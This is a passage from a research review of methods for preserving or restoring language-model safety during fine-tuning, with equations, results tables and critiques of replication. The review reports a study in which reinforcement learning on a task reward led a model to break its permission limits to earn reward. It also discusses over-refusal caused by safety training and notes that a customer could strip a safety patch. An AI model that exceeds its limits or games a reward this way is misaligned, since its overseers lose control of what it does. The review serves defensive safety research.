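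SafeLoRA needs the base model's weights, which companies don't always release. A developer without them can fine-tune the safety-trained model on a few harmful examples and subtract the resulting weights instead. Hsu and colleagues found that this worked about equally well.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) keeps the same test for unsafe layers but changes the remedy. The developer trains a second model on harmful prompts with safe replies, and each layer that fails the test gets a blend of the two updates. With linear merging, that is

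$$\Delta W = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

SafeMERGE could in principle make the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, because it adds new safety training to the selected layers. SafeLoRA can only move the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. SafeMERGE needs safety data as well as a base model. A higher threshold merges more layers, which overwrites more of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

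### Removing single changes and compensating for them

A layer of Llama-2-7B holds millions of weights, and deleting all their changes because the layer as a whole looks unsafe may be wasteful. Wu, Lu and colleagues, in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, go down to individual weights. Their method IRR stands for identify, remove and recalibrate. It starts from a safety vector $v$, which is a set of weight changes that makes a model safer, such as the difference between a safe model and an unsafe version of it. A change $\delta_i$ in weight $i$ counts as unsafe if its sign opposes the vector's:

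$$\delta_i\, v_i < 0$$

IRR removes unsafe changes by returning those weights to their original values. If the safety vector pointed along the safety gradient, removing every change whose sign opposes the vector would leave only changes that are neutral or helpful for safety, to first order. But the sign test is imprecise, because about half of the signs in an update unrelated to safety would oppose the vector by chance.

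Removing so much would hurt the task, so IRR adjusts the changes it keeps. This one-off adjustment is what "recalibrate" means here, and it has nothing to do with ASCENT's repeated recalibration during training. The calculation comes from network pruning. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the squared error in a layer's output. For a linear layer it is proportional to the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$. If the method removes change $q$, the adjustment that disturbs the output least is

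$$e = -\frac{\delta_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\; H^{-1}_{:,q}$$

The entry of $e$ for weight $q$ is exactly $-\delta_q$, which performs the removal, and the other entries are the compensation.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. Fine-tuning changed its weights by $(0.4,\ 0.6)$, and the safety vector is $(-0.5,\ 0.3)$. The first change has the opposite sign to the first entry of the safety vector, so it must be removed. Suppose also that both inputs have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then gives $e = (-0.4,\ 0.32)$, which cancels the first change and increases the second from 0.6 to 0.92 to compensate.

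| Update | Weight changes | Mean squared error in output | Effect on input (1, 1) | Effect on input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| After removal | (0, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After compensation | (0, 0.92) | 0.058 | 0.92 | 0 |

Compensation removes almost two thirds of the error. The last two columns show that on a prompt whose inputs follow the usual pattern, such as $(1, 1)$, compensation restores nearly the whole effect of the update, whether that effect was useful or harmful. The removal remains effective only for prompts with an unusual pattern, such as $(1, 0)$. IRR can therefore separate safety from the task only to the extent that harmful prompts produce different inputs from the data used to calculate $H$. Wu and colleagues applied the method to both LoRA and full fine-tuning, aiming to restore safety.

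Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, replace the sign test with a budget. Their method estimates how much safety the update costs, then chooses which changes to keep so as to maximise utility while limiting the total loss of safety. If $u_i$ is the estimated benefit of keeping change $i$ and $s_i$ its estimated cost in safety, the choice has the form

$$\max_{m_i \in \{0,1\}}\ \sum_i m_i\,u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i\,s_i \le \varepsilon$$

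This is a knapsack problem, and a good approximate answer is to keep the changes that help the task most per unit of harm to safety, until the total harm reaches the limit. This method keeps a change that opposes safety slightly but helps the task a lot, which a pure sign test would discard. It assumes that the harms add up, but two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together.

Safe Delta then adds a compensation vector to reduce the remaining safety loss. The example's algebra can produce such a vector if $H$ is computed from safety prompts. Keeping only the second change, 0.6, changes the output on those prompts by a mean square of 0.36. Setting the first change to −0.48 reduces this to 0.13. The same formula can protect either what the model has just learned or what it knew before, depending on which inputs are used to compute the Hessian. Lu and colleagues report that Safe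 Delta consistently preserved safety on four datasets without reducing the gain from harmless datasets.

### Adding a safety vector

A developer can also leave the task update intact and add something on top. RESTA, the method in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a multiple of a safety vector:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

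The developer gets $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$ by deliberately training the original model on harmful data. The developer hopes that subtracting the resulting change in weights will also undo the damage from other training.

*EnchTable* (2025) uses a similar method to transfer safety to models already specialised in code, mathematics or medicine. Its target is the unsafe-reply rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its tests measure restored safety. The edits consistently lowered the rate of unsafe replies, and their advantage over other methods was largest in medicine. *SLDR* (2026) describes other related methods, including NLSR, which copies parameters for selected neurons from a safe reference model, and Panacea, which adds a perturbation optimised to improve safety without hurting task performance.

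### Repair from a single safety example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues repair a fine-tuned model by training it for ten passes on one harmful question paired with a refusal. To choose the example, they searched 256 candidates for the one that would bring the model closest to both the original model's answers on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model's answers on task prompts. They selected a general question about bypassing security checks, with a two-sentence refusal.

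How well a repair works depends on the refusals used. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%. Repairing it with three general refusals lowered the ASR to between 0% and 0.3%, but a refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

The next table gives results for models fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Each cell lists the original model's utility, followed by the utility and ASR after repair.

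| Model (original ASR) | Database queries | School mathematics | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (1.5%) | 26.4 → 98.3, 0.0% | 76.7 → 84.9, 0.0% | 42.5 → 71.3, 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B (23.6%) | 12.8 → 85.4, 17.0% | 28.5 → 51.2, 16.4% | 39.5 → 62.4, 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (12.1%) | 78.3 → 99.1, 9.7% | 70.6 → 80.7, 9.1% | 51.2 → 73.6, 10.3% |

Zhang and colleagues call this recovery, but on these figures all nine models beat the original on both scores, which is joint improvement. Utility was never more than 0.3 points below plain fine-tuning. The safety gains over the original models are modest. Qwen's are 6 to 10 replies out of 330, about the size of sampling error, while Mistral's are more convincing at 17 to 24 replies. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's interface requires at least ten examples. The repair cut that model's ASR from 12.4% to 0%, the same as the original model's, and left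 accuracy on database queries at 99.8%, compared with 97.5% for the original.

One example can do so much partly because the safety gradient has low rank, so one refusal pushes the weights in much the same direction as hundreds would. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions the loss curves in, not on the size of the model. The theorem assumes a well-behaved loss and covers only the loss on the safety training data. It therefore explains why the model learns that refusal quickly, but not why it refuses other harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

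The range of correction strengths that work can be narrow. One variant skips training and adds the 20 largest pieces of the safety gradient to the weights, scaled by a coefficient. The repair was too weak with a coefficient below about 0.8, and task performance collapsed above 1.2 because the model refused harmless requests. Training on more safety examples also reduced utility without making the model much safer. At the recommended strength, MT-Bench scores stayed level, so the models weren't refusing ordinary questions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them for over-refusal.

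### TRACE: one patch for every fine-tuned version

TRACE trains a safety patch in advance and adds the same patch to every model fine-tuned from a given original. The difficulty is that the patch has to work on weights that don't exist yet. Li and colleagues therefore simulate a customer's training run and train the patch, a LoRA adapter $\phi$, alongside it. Each iteration has two steps:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1};\ \text{harmful and task data})$$

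$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta_\phi\,\nabla_\phi L(\theta_t + \phi_{t-1};\ \text{refusals and task data})$$

The first step damages the model a little more. The second trains the patch to restore refusals in the damaged model without changing its other answers. Repeating the two steps trains the patch on many degrees of damage. The developer then discards the simulated model and keeps $\phi$.

For the simulation, Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 general instructions, with the same one-sentence refusal as the target for every harmful prompt. To simulate customers, they then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on different data, using harmful examples only, a harmless task, or both. After training on only harmful data, undefended models replied safely to between 2% and 18% of harmful prompts, while patched models replied safely to 100% in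 all six settings. After training on mixed data, patched models replied safely to between 94% and 100%. Their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of plain fine-tuning, and applying the patch to the original Llama model lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.3% to 68.0%.

The patch had to be trained on many states of the model. Training it only on the original model raised safe replies from 9.6% to just 16.0%, and training it only on the most damaged state didn't help. Leaving task data out of either step produced a model that repeated the same few tokens.

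Llama Guard rated only 3% to 5% of those meaningless replies as safe, so a low safety score doesn't always mean that a model gave dangerous help. According to a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, an undefended model still refused 58% of harmful requests after training on one of the harmful datasets, whereas the first set of judges had rated no more than 10% of replies as safe. By this second measure, the patch raised refusals from 58% to 96%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the headline result.

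TRACE clearly restores safety. When a patched model replies safely to every prompt, it can't be less safe than the original on that test, so those results meet the second standard. We can't tell whether any meet the third, because Li and colleagues don't report the original models' task scores. Patched Llama's 54% accuracy on mathematics may well be lower than the original model's. Li and colleagues also leave over-refusal to future work, which is a significant gap for a patch that teaches one fixed refusal.

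Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes. Applying it took 0.4 seconds per model, compared with 15 seconds for single-example repair and two minutes for SafeLoRA. The provider has to keep the patched weights private because a customer who had them could subtract the patch or train it away.

### The corrections side by side

Li and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on their models. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 500 harmful examples, alone or mixed with task data. "Safe" is the share of safe replies.

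| Correction | Harmful data only: safe | With summaries: safe, ROUGE-1 | With mathematics: safe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11%, 47% | 12%, 40% |
| RESTA | 15% | 13%, 48% | 21%, 43% |
| EnchTable | 16% | 14%, 48% | 22%, 43% |
| SafeLoRA | 8% | 83%, 8% | 92%, 33% |
| Safe Delta | 12% | 98%, 37% | 98%, 2% |
| Single example | 67% | 47%, 47% | 33%, 40% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100%, 47% | 100%, 40% |

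These results are a competitor's reproductions, in a harsher setting than most of the methods were designed for, and they contradict several of the original claims. Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0% after repairing the same Llama model, even when it had been trained on 1,000 harmful examples. In the reproductions, single-example repair left a third of replies unsafe even in its best case in the table. After harmless training, it also cut accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%. The test prompts, judges and training settings all differ, so it's hard to say which of them explains the conflicting results.

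SafeLoRA and Safe Delta did little for models trained only on harmful data but overcorrected those trained on mixed data. Li and colleagues suggest that mixed training moves the weights further, so these methods suppress more of the update. SafeLoRA's results also depend on its threshold. This test used a fixed threshold of 0.35, whereas Hsu and colleagues had restored safety after harmful training by projecting every layer. A host can't easily choose the right setting for each customer without knowing what data the customer trained on.

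RESTA has the same problem with its strength $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ for a model trained on harmful data and a harmless summariser. Raising $\lambda$ increased the first model's safe replies from 10.5% to 74.4%, but lowered the summariser's score from 50.4% to 6.3%. When they used the TRACE patch as the safety vector in RESTA's rule, the first model's replies were safe 97.8% of the time and the summariser scored 46.3%.

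## Optimiser settings, added safety data and reinforcement learning

A developer who controls the training run may be able to prevent most of the damage instead of repairing it. The main options are gentler training settings, safety examples mixed into the task data, and reinforcement learning.

### Gentler training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the loss of safety, and that it isn't an inherent cost of fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with the settings used in the 2023 study. The attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful prompts was 16.0%. They then varied three settings:

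- the learning rate, which scales the length of each training step
- the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each gradient
- gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each step and so acts like a larger batch

Lower learning rates and larger batches made the model safer, and runs that learned more slowly were given more passes over the data to compensate. The best combination of settings cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 4.6% and raised the MT-Bench score for general helpfulness from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, tuning the optimiser settings cut the ASR from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

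They attribute this to large or noisy steps pushing the model out of its safety basin. When they added random noise to the original weights, the model lost its safety at a noise level that reduced its helpfulness only slightly.

They also propose a moving average of the weights, which needs no safety data:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, and the average $\bar\theta$ starts at the original model. With $\eta = 0.25$, the ASR was 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca. With $\eta = 0.4$, the ASR on Dolly was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

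The formula doesn't explain these results. After $t$ steps, the original weights make up only $\eta^t$ of the average. With $\eta = 0.25$, that is about one part in a million after ten steps, and the average trails the current weights by only a third of a step. The averaged model should therefore behave almost exactly like the plainly fine-tuned one. Perhaps the method instead mixes the original weights back in at every step. Equal steps in one direction could then move the model at most three step lengths from where it started, which would protect safety strongly.

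The next table gives results after fine-tuning on Dolly. The last column is a score on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and higher is better.

| Model and training | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, default settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, moving average | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
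| Qwen2.5-3B, default settings | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned settings | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, moving average | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3-3B, default settings | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Phi-3-3B, tuned settings | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Phi-3-3B, moving average | 1.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% |

Tuning the settings lowered the score on harmless prompts by five to nine points in every model, so part of the safety gain may come from refusing more often. The moving average mostly avoided this drop for Llama and Qwen. But even the best models complied with more than a third of the jailbreaks.

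Kim and colleagues report no scores for the original models, so their results meet only the first standard, which is to lose less safety than plain fine-tuning does. The fine-tuned Llama models were probably both less safe and less helpful than the original. Their highest MT-Bench score was 5.38, whereas Hsu and colleagues measured 6.31 for the original, although the two papers may have used different judges. The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Fine-tuning on 15,000 Orca examples gave an ASR of 0%.

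A low learning rate may reduce task performance more when the model has a specific skill to learn. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that a tenfold lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model less accurate on the task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two. A low learning rate doesn't guarantee safety either. In the ASCENT experiments, plain fine-tuning on news stories made Llama much less safe even at a very low learning rate.

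### Mixing in safety examples

A developer can also add harmful prompts with safe replies to the task data, and few are needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training data and the model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, added safety examples cut the ASR on Dolly to 4.8%, about as much as tuning the settings did, and lowered the MT-Bench score slightly, from 4.46 to 4.30.

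The quality of the safety examples matters. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models on school mathematics with different amounts of safety data. A few examples from the Aegis dataset cut the ASR sharply, but adding more examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe, perhaps because some of its supposedly safe replies are poor. Safer models generally refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that over-refusal increased as more safety examples were added, while the safety gains got smaller, so a small, well-chosen set worked best.

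A model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried to prevent this by adding one harmless prompt written like a jailbreak for every harmful prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on refusals alone refused 74% to 84% of such harmless prompts, depending on the test and on how the researchers chose the training prompts. With the harmless examples added, it refused 30% to 51%. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. However, ASR on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest training prompts, and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones. The drop in refusals seems to justify this rise, though the model is still very cautious with harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

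Other studies have looked for the best proportions. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) found the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which covers a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports that over-refusal nearly doubled when added refusals cut the share of general data from about 49% to 10.6%. It recommends about 40% general data, but the evidence for an exact figure is weak. The safety score of 93.8% and over-refusal rate of 8.8% at that setting would match safe responses to 15 of 16 harmful prompts and refusals of 3 of 34 harmless ones.

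Changing the ratio of safety data to general data doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones and trained all the weights. More general data preserved more ability but reduced the safety gain. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that a larger share of safety data gradually lowered utility. The larger share also improved initial safety, and it helped the model stay safe after later fine-tuning even more. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model might therefore accept a larger share of safety data.

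Changing what the replies say may work better than changing the amount of safety data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, replies that give only reasons kept their advantage at every size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. Most of these studies, though not *DataRx*, examine safety training itself, so their best proportions may not carry over to fine-tuning on a narrow task.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

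Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that someone else usually wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems that a program can check, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $f$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model being trained and $\pi_0$ the original. The second term penalises answers that the original model would have been unlikely to give, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

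*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* gives a condition under which this training leaves safety unchanged. It treats each answer as following one of a fixed set of paths $r$, each with a probability of success $g(r)$ and a probability of being safe $s(r)$. The best possible model multiplies the original probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in safety is then

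$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

If success and safety are statistically independent across the original model's paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If no reply can earn a reward, every path has the same weight and the refusal rate stays at 90%. If instead complying earns a reward half the time, refusing never does, and $\beta = 0.5$, then compliance gets a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and refusal a weight of 1. The refusal rate falls to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.272)$, or about 77%.

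The theorem's main weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. Training on mathematics never rewards replies to harmful requests, so independence holds trivially for those requests and the theorem predicts no change. But ordinary fine-tuning damages safety because training on some prompts changes the replies to others, which the theorem leaves out. A second result bounds the change when independence fails, using the $\chi^2$ divergence between the original and trained models, but the bound is often too loose to help. If training moved all the probability to a path that the original model took 10% of the time, the bound on the change in safety would be 3, although safety can't change by more than 1.

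The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and five sets of harmful prompts. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. The detailed results are less reassuring than these averages. The table shows models trained on mathematics after safety training, with harmful replies measured on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests.

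| Model | Harmful replies | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 77.2% | 10.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 76.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| After supervised training (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| After supervised training (s1.1) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

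Both models trained with reinforcement learning gave more harmful replies on this test, and the rise for the larger one is too big to be sampling error. The average improvement came mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without safety training, whose rate of harmful replies fell from 62.6% to 52.6% with one training algorithm and to 38.0% with another. The rate rose in all four other comparisons on the same prompts.

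The comparison with supervised training is also unequal, because the supervised models used different data and learned far more. Reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's MATH500 score by less than a point and its AIME score by one problem out of 30, and training that changes a model so little should do little damage.

### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

Chen and colleagues offer better evidence, because they trained both ways on the same tasks. They used four Llama and Qwen models and measured the gain on the task and the average loss on other tests, two of which were safety tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in points, were:

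| Training task | Supervised: gain, loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning achieved larger gains on two of the three tasks, with almost no loss elsewhere. The losses are averages over safety and other abilities, so they don't show exactly how safety changed.

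Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings, so the penalty that the theory above relies on probably isn't what protects the model. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to *on-policy* data, meaning answers the current model produced itself. The model already gives these answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them changes its behaviour less. Supervised training got much of the same benefit when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass and the researchers kept only the correct ones, but answers from the original model alone weren't enough.

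*RL's Razor* (2025) similarly concludes that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task diverge from the original model's, whichever training method is used. Chen and colleagues found that this relation doesn't always hold.

Later work doesn't confirm that reinforcement learning preserves safety by default. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with ordinary chat models. The models trained with reinforcement learning had higher toxicity scores (31.4% against 17.7%) and gave more stereotyped replies (14.4% against 4.9%). They also refused 15.8% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5%. But at least one of them, DeepScaleR, had learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model before its reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the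 effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests a case where safety and reward are clearly not independent, because breaking a rule helps the model earn its reward. The original model completed tasks within its permissions in 72.9% of attempts, and training on the task reward alone cut this to 25.0%. Adding a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%, and the model also did more useful work than the original. Safety and helpfulness therefore improved together, although safety here means obeying limits during a task, not refusing harmful requests. The result suggests that a checkable reward protects safety only if unsafe shortcuts don't increase it.

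### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model to be safe can undo some of what it learned. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, one of the supervised models in the earlier comparison, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, has long chains of reasoning.

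| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain kept most of the reasoning gain, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful replies as the original.

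Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but their procedure was harsh. They trained all the weights on safety data alone, with no reasoning problems mixed in, and one of their datasets taught the model to think very briefly. The source of the data also seems to matter. Training on SafeChain, which was generated by a DeepSeek model, lowered another DeepSeek-derived model's accuracy on a hard science test by only one point. However, that model's harmful replies fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

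*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the importance of this match by rewriting safety data to resemble the target model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with the original DirectRefusal data, and safety stayed about the same. This fits the evidence for on-policy data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a better balance between safety and reasoning when reinforcement learning replaces supervised safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses several checkable rewards to try to make reasoning models safer without reducing their general ability. The loss of ability from safety training therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers do the training.

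### Rewarding safe and useful answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the training goal. Refusal training teaches the model to decide whether a request is acceptable and then comply or refuse. This works badly for *dual-use* questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded question about the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious.

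Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of helpfulness and safety, $r = h \cdot s$, as the reward. For a small change in an answer,

$$\Delta r \approx s\,\Delta h + h\,\Delta s$$

so a helpful but unsafe answer gains most from becoming safer, and a safe but unhelpful one gains most from becoming more useful. Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, a refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.54, so the model learns to give the overview.

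Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model judged whether each reply broke OpenAI's policy, then graded the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4. The version given safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its helpfulness grade was more than a point higher. The scale accounts for some of that difference, because a bare refusal gets a 1 and a reply that offers safe alternatives can get a 3.

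OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Now it must avoid replies that would make harm materially easier, so it can give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. This removes some of the apparent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because some answers that used to count as unsafe no longer do, but the trade-off remains for details that are both useful and dangerous.

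Human ratings suggest that the gain isn't only a matter of definition. Reviewers who hadn't seen the policy compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe.

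GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, including nine points in safety on dual-use prompts, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These experiments compare two kinds of safety training, but neither model was then fine-tuned on a new task. Safe completions might survive such fine-tuning better than a fixed refusal sentence, or a model might quickly go back to giving full answers. Testing this would require a judge that reads the content of each reply, because the keyword tests common in fine-tuning research would count a safe overview without an apology as a successful attack.

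## Whether gains in both hold across tasks, models and measures

Most of the results so far come from teams testing methods they designed themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, tested methods that others had designed. In June 2026 they compared plain LoRA fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, which corrects the update after training.

They argue that safety researchers often pick training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would pick whatever works best on the task. They therefore used four tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice school science (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. For each model and task, they tried four LoRA settings and saved the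 model after each of five passes over the data, which gave 20 checkpoints to choose from. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

### How often both scores improve

For plain LoRA, they report the most accurate checkpoint in each of the 16 combinations of model and task. For SafeLoRA, they report both the most accurate checkpoint and the safest. All these checkpoints were more accurate than the original model, so accuracy and safety both improved whenever harmful replies became rarer. The table counts the combinations in which both improved.

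| Checkpoint | All 16 | Without Qwen-4B (12) | GSM8K and Science10k only (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Even plain fine-tuning sometimes improved both safety and helpfulness, so a loss of safety isn't inevitable. But three of the five cases where it did came from Qwen-4B, which started with 27.0% harmful replies, compared with 5.1% to 9.4% for the other models, and so had far more room to improve.

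The fairest comparison is SafeLoRA's nine successes against plain LoRA's five. The figure of 13 overstates SafeLoRA's success because it comes from choosing the safest checkpoint on the same questions used to score safety, and there is no matching figure for the safest plain LoRA checkpoint. One of plain LoRA's five successes and two of SafeLoRA's nine depend on a drop of about one percentage point in harmful replies, which sampling error could explain. SafeLoRA also missed a tenth success, with Llama-8B on ARC, by a single reply.

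The results vary a lot between tasks, even for the same model. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of harmful replies.

| Model and task | Original | Plain LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
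| Llama-1B, Science10k | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |

SafeLoRA did better than plain LoRA on both safety and accuracy for Qwen-4B on GSM8K, but worse on both for Qwen-8B on Science10k. Across all 16 combinations, it was better on both scores in four and worse on both in five. On the Llama models, it reduced accuracy in seven of eight cases, by 0.1 to 8 points. It also made Llama-8B less safe on Science10k, which a developer couldn't have predicted from that model's GSM8K result.

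In the ASCENT experiments, SafeLoRA did not make a model safer than the original in any of 16 settings. Qi and colleagues always corrected ten layers and tested with jailbreak prompts, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues could choose among 20 checkpoints and mostly tested with plain requests. Either difference could matter, but neither study isolates their effects.

### Some accuracy gains may be gains in formatting

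The accuracy comparison also has a problem, because the original Llama-1B scored worse than guessing would on two benchmarks. It scored 19.3% on ARC, where most questions have four options, and 42.1% on BoolQ, where they have two. The model must have lost marks for answers that the scoring script couldn't parse, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in format may have lowered some scores.

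The original Llama-8B scored 45.9% on GSM8K in their tests, but Qi and colleagues measured 82.4% for the same model. Plain LoRA raised the score to 68.5%, still well below what Qi and colleagues measured before any fine-tuning. So it is unclear whether the model got better at mathematics or only learned to format its answers as expected. Correct formatting is useful to a developer, but a better prompt or a more tolerant scoring script might achieve the same thing without changing the weights.

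### One-word answers and unreliable judges

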